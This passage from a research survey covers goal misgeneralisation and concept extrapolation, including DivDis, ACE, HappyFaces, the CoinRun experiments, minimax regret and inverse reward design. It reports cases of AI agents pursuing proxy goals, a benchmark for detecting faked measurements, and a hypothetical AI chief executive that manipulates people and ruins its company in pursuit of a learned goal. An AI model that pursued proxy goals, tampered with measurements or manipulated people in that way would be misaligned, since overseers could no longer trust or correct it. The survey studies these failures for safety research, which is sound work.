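Here ŷᵢ is the i-th head's answer, and D_KL is the same Kullback-Leibler divergence that de Blanc used. It compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent.

Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information between the heads rather than simply rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer depends on the same feature. If the first head relies on the text, so does its opposite. Their mutual information is as high as it would be if they always agreed, so DivDis penalises both cases.

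This choice also explains why DivDis works best near a mix rate of 50 per cent. Suppose half the unlabelled faces smile, half the pictures say HAPPY, and the two heads have correctly learned expression and text. At a mix rate of 50 per cent, the text doesn't help predict the expression, so the mutual information is zero. It rises to about 0.19 bits at 25 per cent and about 0.53 bits at 10 per cent, where the maximum is 1. The penalty therefore pushes the heads away from the correct answer when conflicts are rare. To reach zero at a mix rate of 10 per cent, the heads would have to disagree on half the pictures, although text and expression conflict in only a tenth of them, so at least one head would be wrong on at least 40 per cent of the pictures.

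### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that fits the labels, which researchers call simplicity bias. Lee and colleagues tested whether DivDis could overcome this bias, using pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the labelled set, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. The intended label was the vehicle, but the digit was much easier to recognise. Ordinary training and two methods designed for weaker correlations did no better than chance on a mixture of all four combinations. DivDis was right more than 75 per cent of the time, and one labelled picture was enough to identify its better head.

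Training several networks separately does not solve the problem, because they all have the same bias. Lee and colleagues showed this with Waterbirds, a data set of land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds. They removed every labelled picture in which the bird did not match its background, then measured each method's accuracy on the one of the four bird and background combinations it handled worst. Separately trained networks scored 34.8 per cent, and DivDis scored 82.4 per cent. Using extra labels to choose the best of the separate networks raised their score only to 36.0 per cent, because none of them had learned to recognise the birds reliably.

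Aligned AI later claimed that its own method could overcome a strong simplicity bias too. In its labelled pictures, smiling faces had a red bar under them and frowning faces had a blue one. A network can distinguish red from blue far more easily than a smile from a frown. The company said its algorithm, which it had also used in a video game, still separated expression from colour. The announcement gave no scores for this test, and a reader asked how anyone could know that the algorithm was choosing between the two features.

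A person can check by looking at the pictures on which the two classifiers disagree. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, did this with a data set based on an apocryphal story about a military tank detector that had learned only to recognise the weather. They trained a classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark ones, and it sorted new pictures by brightness. Their algorithm then used unlabelled pictures to find a second classifier. They displayed the picture that the first classifier most confidently labelled a tank and the second a forest, and the picture for which these labels were reversed. A person could tell from these two pictures that the second classifier recognised tanks. The demonstration included no accuracy figures, but it shows how an AI could ask someone who knows nothing about neural networks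 which meaning was intended.

### How many meanings a label has

Armstrong acknowledged on AXRP that saying HappyFaces has only two features is a human judgment. His example was a set of pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other, labeled "zero" when both are zeros and "one" when both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a classifier could get every label right from just the upper-left curve of the top zero, or from any other piece of either digit, so there are hundreds of usable features.

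The unlabelled pictures determine which of these features matter. It is useful to distinguish top from bottom if many of the pictures show a zero above a one or a one above a zero, and left from right if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another. The algorithm doesn't need to distinguish features that always appear together, because it doesn't matter which of them it uses.

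This partly answers Filan's objection that a concept always has countless possible extensions. The machine needs to consider only the extensions that classify its new data differently, rather than all of them in advance. But someone must still collect those data, and in HappyFaces the designers made sure that the features that conflicted were text and expression.

Even with only four combinations of expression and text, the labels have more than two possible meanings. Smiling faces marked HAPPY are labelled "happy" and unsmiling faces marked SAD are labelled "sad", but each of the other two combinations could be either. This allows four classifiers. One follows the expression, one follows the text, a third answers "happy" if either sign of happiness is present, and a fourth does so only if both are. The fourth might be the safest choice for an AI that is supposed to make people happy, because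 it rejects a picture if either the face or the text suggests otherwise. The benchmark excludes the last two classifiers, so a single human answer can identify the right one. If it allowed all four, the AI would need a second answer.

A commenter on the benchmark argued that the task was a form of clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups by similarity, use the labelled pictures to identify the two familiar groups, and build both classifiers by labelling the other two groups in opposite ways. The commenter expected semi-supervised clustering, which also uses the labelled pictures to form the groups, to work better. The commenter added that if clustering did badly, that might be a sign that an AI needs more than two classifiers to be ready for every possible split.

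The objection is largely right about the technique. The method that Armstrong and his colleagues eventually published also relies on pictures forming distinct groups, and places the boundaries between classifiers where there are few pictures. The task differs from ordinary clustering because the algorithm must return several rules that all fit the labels, so that a person can choose between them.

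Another participant asked how to stop contestants from cropping the pictures so that one classifier received only the face and the other only the text. Aligned AI would consider this cheating, because it uses a person's knowledge of what the features are. The critic who had raised clustering replied that a customer buying a safety product would want the engineers to use that knowledge. The company agreed, and the critic accepted its explanation that the benchmark was meant as a model of monitoring. Engineers would build a system using everything they knew, and the algorithm would alert them when features they had not thought to separate stopped occurring together.

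### Tests on other pictures

The most thorough independent test is *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), by Benoit, Jiang and colleagues at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne and IBM. It compared DivDis with D-BAT, a rival algorithm from *Agree to Disagree* (2022). D-BAT trains its classifiers to agree on the labelled data and to disagree on as much of the unlabelled data as possible. Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone would pick the best classifier each algorithm found, so a user couldn't count on results this good.

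On the pictures of digits and vehicles, DivDis did best when half the unlabelled pictures were cross type, and D-BAT did best when all of them were. At other mix rates, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. Adjusting the algorithms' settings or adding more classifiers did not restore it. This is a serious limitation because a user without labels for the new data will usually not know the mix rate.

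The choice of network mattered almost as much. On Waterbirds and on a set of pictures of household and office objects, switching from the best network to the second best reduced accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no single network was best on both. The right choice also depended on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and ran D-BAT with each of two purpose-built sets of unlabelled pictures. With one set, a simple network scored 89.2 per cent and the more elaborate ResNet18 scored 56.7 per cent. With the other, the simple network scored 55.4 per cent and ResNet18 scored 77.0 per cent.

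They also proved that disagreement alone cannot guarantee a good result. For a thousand unlabelled pictures, one can construct 1,999 classifiers that all fit the training labels but do no better than chance at the intended task, with any two agreeing on at most half of the new pictures. Almost all the ways in which classifiers can disagree mean nothing to people. Two heads find meaningful features only when the network already tends to learn such features. The network's bias toward certain features therefore plays the role that "simple" plays in Armstrong's definition of a natural refactoring, and the user has to hope that this bias matches human preferences.

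Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tried to remove the dependence on a particular mix rate. Aligned AI partly funded the work and has applied for a patent on the method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), so this is not an independent test. The user gives ACE a minimum mix rate, say 10 per cent. From a thousand unlabelled pictures, ACE picks the fifty for which the first head most strongly predicts "sad" and the second "happy", and the fifty with the strongest reverse predictions. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently about these hundred pictures and lets them agree about the other nine hundred. In practice, it repeats this on small batches and gradually increases the number of pictures.

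The paper proves that the correct pair of classifiers minimizes the ACE penalty as long as the true rate of each kind of conflict is at least the minimum the user set. The correct pair minimizes the DivDis penalty only at the mix rate that makes the two features independent, which is 50 per cent when the labels are balanced, and the D-BAT penalty only at 100 per cent. The guarantee is fairly weak, because incorrect pairs may have an equally low penalty and because ordinary training, with no penalty for agreement, also satisfies it.

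Daniels and colleagues tested the algorithms on six data sets with mix rates from 10 to 100 per cent. With the minimum set to 10 per cent, ACE was the best method when the true rate was 10 per cent, but did worse as conflicts became more common. With the minimum set to 50 per cent, it was the best at true rates of 50 per cent and above, but performed poorly below that. The user therefore still needs a reasonable estimate of the mix rate. The researchers suggest trying several minimums and choosing the highest that does not sharply increase the penalty on held-out pictures. This worked fairly well, but they used the true mix rates and test results to decide what counted as a sharp increase.

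All these tests used labelled data in which the two features always occurred together. A commenter on HappyFaces noted that in the original Waterbirds the correlation is strong but imperfect, as it often is in natural data. Some labelled water birds stand on land, so the labels do contain evidence about which feature is correct. Daniels and colleagues ran the algorithms on this version as well, with the following accuracies in per cent:

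| Method | Bird type, average | Background, average | Bird type, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

DivDis and the better version of ACE both did better than ordinary training. The difference between them on the worst combination is too small to mean much, because DivDis's score varied by about 8 points between runs. ACE was clearly better at learning the background as a separate concept. D-BAT did worse than ordinary training at recognising birds, so encouraging disagreement can make a classifier worse when the labels are already informative.

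The test closest to Armstrong's original concern involved tampering with measurements, as in the carbon dioxide sensor example. Daniels and colleagues used two existing benchmarks in which a language model must distinguish real successes from cases where someone has faked the measurements. The measurements in the trusted data are always accurate, so "the outcome was good" and "the measurements look good" fit that data equally well. ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method in one benchmark and fell further behind in the other, though it beat the simpler methods there. The best method learns from tampering that leaves the measurements contradicting one another. ACE does not need such contradictions, so it could be useful against a system skilled enough to avoid them.

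ACE still needs unlabelled examples of successful tampering, just as it needs cross-type pictures in HappyFaces. An AI that must see many such cases before it detects the ambiguity may already have acted on the wrong meaning. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train disagreeing classifiers without a separate set of unfamiliar data. Daniels and colleagues identify another problem, which more unlabelled data would not necessarily solve. Two classifiers trained to disagree on the new pictures can do so by using some unrelated feature of them, while both still fit the original labels.

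## A game agent that learned the wrong goal

An agent that has learned the wrong goal acts on it, rather than just mislabeling a picture as a classifier would. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that OpenAI researchers built to test how agents cope with levels they have never played. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent's character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. The only reward is for getting the coin. The level ends when the agent gets the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they like.

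The coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on these levels, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the monsters and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran straight past the coin.

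The obstacles varied widely across the training levels, which taught the agents to play well but not to pursue the coin rather than the right-hand end. For that, the coin's position had to vary too. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. This fix is easy if the designers already know which two features to separate, but in a more complicated system they may not know.

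### When a failure counts as the wrong goal

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a compact definition of goal misgeneralisation, based on that of Langosco and colleagues. Let R be the reward the designers intended, E the training levels and E′ the test levels. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and π_R is a policy that maximises the expected value of R. An agent with policy π has misgeneralised its goal if there is another reward R′ such that:

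- on E, π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R
- on E′, π ≈ π_R′, but π_R′ ≉ π_R

Here ≈ means "behaves approximately like". In CoinRun, R is 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and R′ is 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. The agent behaves like a maximiser of R′ in both sets of levels, whereas a maximiser of R would behave this way only in the training levels.

This definition needs some restriction on R′, because an observer can invent a reward that fits almost any behaviour, even that of an agent that is simply stuck. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of an agent's path τ through a level. In one, it is pursuing one of a set of possible goals. In the other, it is a "device", which follows a fixed rule with no goal. The probability of the path under each explanation is

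p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

where η gives the prior probability of each goal R or device d. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but p_agent is greater than p_device on average.

Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities in a small grid where any accessible square could be the goal. One policy still went to the goal's old position after the goal moved, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was an agent. Another policy had memorised a route and moved at random once its starting point changed, and the test gave a probability of 0.067 that it was an agent. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments. Someone also has to choose the prior over goals, much as someone has to decide what counts as "simple" in Armstrong's definition of a natural refactoring.

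Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it perform well there. Otherwise, it fails because it lacks the skill. Their definition also covers systems trained without rewards. They gave a language model ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns, in which the model asked for each unknown before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

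In another of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do this by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost more and more points, even though it could observe its own reward. An agent that stood still would have scored about zero, so the agent's skill at following made the result worse.

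Even when an agent clearly has the wrong goal, it can be hard to tell what that goal is. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the end wall" predict the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested which goal the agent had by letting it pass through the wall. They trained the agent using an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually was in training, but the actor carried on through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic alone would have got it wrong.

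### Two candidate rewards and one question

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without giving it any reward in the changed levels. They used an unpublished algorithm that Aligned AI also called ACE:

1. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, for 200 million time steps. This supplied examples of situations with and without a reward.
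2. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. Since a single image does not show how fast the character is moving, each record combined the last two images with a grey bar for the agent's action.
3. ACE compared these records with the training data and produced two candidate rewards. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end, and the other to getting the coin.
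4. In one version, the agent then used the average of the two candidates. In the other, it showed a person two images, each of which scored highly under one candidate, and the person chose the correct one.
5. The version that received an answer trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins. It calculated its own reward from the chosen candidate and never received the game's real one.

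The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 other levels with randomly placed coins. They also tested a simple policy that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the simple policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple right-moving policy | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
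| ACE, after one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The simple policy shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident, because the coin is often in its way. Over 50,000 levels, chance differences in the levels would typically change a score by only about 0.2 points, so they don't explain the standard agent's lead of 3.63 points. But that lead probably comes from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues show the standard agent jumping repeatedly against the right-hand wall while the coin is in view behind the agent.

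The averaging agent gained 6.29 points over the standard agent without any human answer. This suggests that ACE's candidates contained useful information about the coin. An agent that maximises the average still has a reason to reach the right-hand end, however. If getting the coin ends the level, as in the original game, it can earn both halves of its reward only by going right first and then coming back, which gives it more chances to die or get stuck. This may partly explain why the human answer added another 6.28 points. (Whether averaging is a good policy in general is a separate question.)

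After the answer, the ACE agent also acted more as if it were looking for the coin. In the level where the standard agent got stuck against the wall, the ACE agent turned back and got the coin. In another level, monsters near the coin kept the standard agent at the left, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin and ended the level before the monsters could reach it.

### Does this solve the problem?

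The paper is subtitled "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", but Armstrong and colleagues conclude only that success in one test environment is "a good start". Their best agent still missed the coin in 28.3 per cent of levels in that environment. They did not report how well an agent does when trained with the real reward on randomly placed coins, so readers cannot tell how many of the misses came from a remaining error in the goal and how many from poor play.

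The researchers also did not control for the ACE agent's 100,000 extra time steps of practice on levels like those in the test. They could have given the standard agent the same practice with a reward for going right. The extra practice was short compared with the original 200 million steps of training, and it does not easily explain why the ACE agent turned back for the coin, but it may account for some of the improvement.

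Readers also cannot compare these scores directly with the original study's. Armstrong and colleagues note that their figure for the standard agent is quite different from Langosco and colleagues' figure. One of the original researchers confirmed to them that the earlier study used a different baseline, but considered the new scoring reasonable. The 59 per cent was the score of an ordinary agent with no remedy for goal misgeneralisation, although Kahn described it in press coverage as the previous best result. The experiment therefore does not show whether ACE is better than other remedies.

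Armstrong and colleagues call the algorithm "proprietary" and do not explain how it constructs the two candidates, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment from the description. The image algorithm that Aligned AI's researchers helped publish in 2025 has the same name, but the tests described earlier did not involve a game-playing agent.

As in HappyFaces, one answer was enough because there were only two candidates and one of them was right. If neither is right, the agent uses the answer to pick the less bad one and then trains on it.

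The agent also needed a lot of unrewarded experience in the new levels. It explored for up to 2,500 time steps before it could ask its question, and its mistakes did no harm because it was playing a game. Kahn compares this with the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. He says its training data included pedestrians only in crosswalks, and she was crossing elsewhere. The car had no chance to see 50 such pedestrians first. Armstrong told Kahn that the method made good progress with half as many examples, which would still have been too many for the car.

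The experiment is decent evidence that an agent can find the intended goal from unrewarded experience and one human answer, at least in a game where the relevant choice is between two visible features, but it does not justify the word "solving".

### Choosing the levels that expose the wrong goal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues change how training chooses its levels, to keep the agent from settling on the wrong goal. In one of their tasks, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner.

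Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in one training level out of a thousand. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets a reward of 1 in the other 999 levels and 0 in this one, so it averages 0.999, while a perfect mouse would average 1. Ordinary training optimises the average reward, so it puts very little pressure on the mouse to change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the unusual level "distinguishing", because the proxy goal and the true goal require different behaviour there.

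They prove a general version of this point. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If the proportion of distinguishing levels is at most ε, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal in every level. Whether training finds such a policy depends on what the network learns most easily.

Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the reward a policy gets in a level and the most that any policy could get there:

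G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V(π; θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. The mouse that goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there, but a regret of 1 in the unusual level. Minimax regret training searches for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. An adversary, another part of the training program, searches for levels where the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

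An adversary that looked for low rewards could choose mazes where walls completely surround the cheese. The mouse would learn nothing from these mazes, because no policy could do better. The mouse's regret in such a maze is zero, so an adversary that looks for high regret has no reason to choose it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret is within ε of the best possible reward after deployment, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. When a policy can see the whole level, zero regret is achievable in every level at once, so a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, including those it meets after deployment. The guarantee requires an adversary that can find the worst levels and a reward that is correct in them.

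The researchers tested this idea on three grid tasks with varying proportions of distinguishing levels, from one in 100,000 to one in ten:

- **Cheese in the Corner:** the mouse should find the cheese, but it can learn to go to the top left corner.
- **Cheese on a Dish:** the cheese and a dish are usually in the same place, so the mouse can learn to go to the dish.
- **Keys and Chests:** the mouse gets its reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so most of the keys are useless.

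With ordinary training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks unless about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the dish task, about 1 per cent was enough. The share needed varies by task, so the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

The researchers compared this with two adversaries. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and reuses them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to its training levels. In the corner task, both worked when only 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL had the exact value of the highest possible reward in each level, it was robust in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

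That value is usually unavailable, so a more practical version estimates it from the highest reward the agent has achieved in the level. This estimate failed badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The mouse seldom did well in levels with few chests, so its best result there stayed low. The adversary therefore underestimated the mouse's regret there and selected too few of the levels it most needed to practise.

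The adversary also needs a way to reach distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the method could not help if training contained none. When the researchers allowed changes that could do this, ACCEL could prevent the error even if training started without any distinguishing levels. But someone has to give the adversary the ability to make the relevant change, such as moving the cheese out of the corner.

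A more basic limitation, which separates this approach from concept extrapolation, is that Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. The cheese task meets this assumption because the program rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever it is. The designers have already decided what the goal means in the new cases, so the adversary only has to find those cases. In Armstrong's version of CoinRun, the agent has no reward for levels where the coin has moved, so it cannot calculate its regret there. Similarly, an adversary could find a smiling face marked SAD, but it could not tell whether the right label was "happy".

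### Asking for help in time

If the training process cannot reach any levels that distinguish the possible goals, the agent may have to ask for help after deployment. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent could ask the expert to choose its next action, which is much more help than the single answer in the ACE experiment.

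They first had the agent ask for help whenever it was uncertain what to do next, and tried five measures of uncertainty. All five increased the number of coins it collected. But the agent mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall and the level did not end as it had in training. By then it had usually passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was what had changed since training.

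A detector for unusual images did a little better, and one that used the agent's internal representation of the images did better still. But an agent that asked for help at random times did about as well as the best of these methods, and clearly better than the uncertainty-based ones. Although the expert's actions helped the agent, there was little sign that it had learned when it needed them.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. The program that received the game's images asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the first agent's internal representation, asked 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent, mostly near ledges. The first agent could earn every reward in training without representing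 the coin, and the researchers concluded that it probably did not represent the coin at all.

A concept extrapolation algorithm that works only with the features an agent has already learned cannot propose "get the coin" if the coin is not among them. ACE used images from the game, which may have avoided this problem. There is also some evidence that the agent did represent the coin. In the original experiment, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for deciding when to hand over control, which covers a wider range of environments and uses experts the agent has not worked with in training.

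### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Designers could choose better training levels if they knew which proxy goals an agent was likely to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It picked the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it seems to have preferred colour to shape.

A follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. It attributes the preference to which colour channel of the image the agent happens to use to detect its goal. Agents trained identically except for the random seed could develop different preferences. This is also a reason for caution about the ACE scores, since testing one agent on 50,000 levels does not measure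 how much the result would vary between training runs.

Other regularities may be easier to predict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others had a second goal in a later stage of training. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and used part of the results to give each object a score. For about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences among unfamiliar objects were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this. In these mazes, shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did.

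The agents often kept their first-stage preferences through the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, such as their colour, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the goals could substantially change the agents' final preferences. If the same holds in CoinRun, the ACE agent may have kept some of its tendency to run right even after training on the correct reward, which could explain some of the coins it missed.

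Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The method represents the agent by a few numbers that determine how it responds to different features, and simulates how each stage of training would change those numbers. Its predictions were accurate, even for kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit it. But Brown and Young knew when they built the method that the objects differed only in colour and shape. To predict how an agent would treat a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, a designer would first have to realise that "pedestrian" and "crosswalk" were separate features.

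## When people themselves do not know how a value extends

The person who corrected the CoinRun agent knew the coin was the goal. Armstrong also invented a case where the people giving the answers would be unsure themselves.

Armstrong imagines a company that trains an AI to be its chief executive, using examples of good and bad business decisions and the changes in share price that followed. He supposes that the designers have already prevented crude failures, such as the AI hacking the stock ticker. The AI then has the company develop semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as companions and personal assistants. It gives prototypes to the shareholders at their annual meeting. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good. But the shareholders now own the only such bears. The bears bring them prestige,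 listen sympathetically, and run their social media accounts so well that their owners become more popular. The AI planned all of this, and it manipulated people without breaking any law.

Armstrong tried to design a plan that most readers would neither approve nor condemn immediately. He was uncomfortable about the brain tissue, but noted that people already have relationships with less sentient beings, such as pets. He wanted to know more about whether the bears could suffer and what they preferred, and thought he could end up approving or condemning the plan.

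The plan raises two questions. The first is whether the shareholders are better off now that their shares are worthless but they have the bears. They can say roughly how much money the bears are worth to them. If the AI got this wrong, it misread what people want, and more feedback would correct it. Feedback would also correct an AI that hacked the ticker, because nobody who asks for a higher share price is asking for a false display.

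Few people have a settled view on the other question, whether anyone should make such bears. Their answers may depend on whether they first think of pets, medical research or servitude. If the company collected a thousand more opinions, it would measure the disagreement more precisely but not resolve it. New facts, such as evidence that the bears feel pain, might settle the matter for some people, but others might still disagree about how much that pain counts.

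People can hold a value strongly and still not know how it extends. In his slides, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. While Croatia belonged to a communist Yugoslavia, he never had to rank these loyalties, but he had to when the country broke up in the 1990s. An interviewer in 1985 could have recorded all his opinions without learning which side he would take, because he might not have known either.

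### What asking can settle

Armstrong said on the AXRP podcast that asking a person is a stopgap for systems much less capable than people. He thinks getting the right extension onto the list of candidates is harder than choosing it from the list.

An AI also needs to know when to ask and what to mention. *Value generalisation 2*, a 2026 post, divides the way people handle a strange case into three steps. They notice that the situation doesn't fit, find the features that the first description left out, and weigh the relevant concepts. According to the post, language models are good at the third step but weak at the first two. Its example adapts the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. The version given to Claude Fable 5 described the chicken only as a small pale fellow, whom Diogenes grips by the neck and argues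 is too stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was clearly human and suggested that Diogenes use a chicken instead. One prompt is weak evidence about language models in general, but a supervisor who received the same description from an AI would probably make the same mistake.

When people have no settled view, the wording of a question can determine their answer. In a discussion of Armstrong's ideas, one commenter suggested that the AI should ask people how they want to be consulted and, if that didn't help, choose at random or take an average. Another commenter worried that the AI would word its questions to get the answers it wanted, so he proposed limiting it to triggering a report on its internal state, which people would then inspect. Both suggestions could make the consultation fairer, but people would still have to form a view.

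### Two rewards and three plans

Suppose the AI chief executive has to choose a plan before anyone has settled the question. It has two candidate rewards. Reward A treats the bears as objects, and Reward B also counts the bears' own interests. The following scores are invented:

| Plan | Reward A | Reward B | Average | Worst case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the living bears to anyone | 12 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 16 |
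| Make a few, with welfare inspections | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Sell ordinary plush bears | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

- **Averaging:** The AI sells living bears to anyone. If B is right, it does 6 points worse than it would have done with plush bears.
- **Worst case:** The AI compares each plan's lower score and sells plush bears. If A is right, it gives up 10 points.
- **Caution in proportion to disagreement:** The AI subtracts a fraction of the gap from the average. If the fraction is a tenth, the plans score 2.4, 3 and 2, so it makes a few bears. It gives up 6 points if A is right and 1 if B is right. Someone has to choose the fraction, however. Below about 0.05 the AI sells living bears to anyone, and above 0.3 it sells plush ones.
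- **Avoiding ambiguity:** The AI rejects any plan on which the rewards disagree much, so it sells plush bears. It would also reject a fourth plan that scored 20 under A and 5 under B, although both rewards rank that plan first. An AI that used the worst case would accept it.
- **Asking:** Suppose a question costs 1 point in delay and the two rewards are equally likely. If people know the answer, the AI can expect 12 or 2 points, which averages 7, or 6 after the delay. That beats every plan in the table. If they don't know and their answer is no better than a coin toss, the AI sells living bears half the time and plush bears half the time. Judged by the average of the two rewards, it then expects 3 points, or 2 after the delay, and would have done better to make a few bears without asking.

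These results also depend on how the two sets of scores compare. Adding 3 to every score under B changes neither which option is best under B nor the order of the averages. But the worst cases become −1, 4 and 2, so the cautious AI now makes a few living bears. Doubling B's original scores changes the averages to 2, 4 and 3, so the averaging AI makes a few as well. There is no agreed way to decide how many points of suffering in a bear equal one point of benefit to a shareholder.

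Armstrong made a similar point on the AXRP podcast about how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth. He thinks the exchange rate is undefined for anyone who hasn't worked it out, but most of the answers people might give would not lead to a world without art or a world without people. He therefore suggested combining the candidate rewards with diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms, so that a huge gain under one cannot easily make up for a disaster under another. In the example, adding 5 to every score makes them all positive. Adding the logarithms then ranks the plans in the same order as multiplying their two scores. The products are 17, 66 and 49, so the AI chooses the plan with the highest product, which is to make a few bears.

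Armstrong called this kind of mixing a placeholder rather than a full method. It works best when the candidates are compatible, such as promoting human flourishing and making paperclips, and badly when they conflict, such as causing suffering and preventing it. Filan asked why an AI that averaged "happiness will still be good tomorrow" with "happiness will be bad tomorrow" wouldn't stop caring about happiness. Armstrong replied that happiness could just as well count for twice as much tomorrow as for nothing, and that such departures cancel out. Filan pointed out that they cancel only if the AI already treats them as equally likely.

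### Inverse reward design

The best-developed version of the cautious approach treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. A robot that maximises her reward function as written may drive through lava the first time it encounters any.

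With inverse reward design, the robot instead asks which rewards would have made Alice's choice sensible on her test maps. It calculates

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice gave the terrain features, and w is a set she might have meant. M̃ is the test environment, and φ̃ describes the terrain the robot crosses when it follows w̃ there. The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees her reward, and Z(w) corrects for weights that would make every reward she could have written look good.

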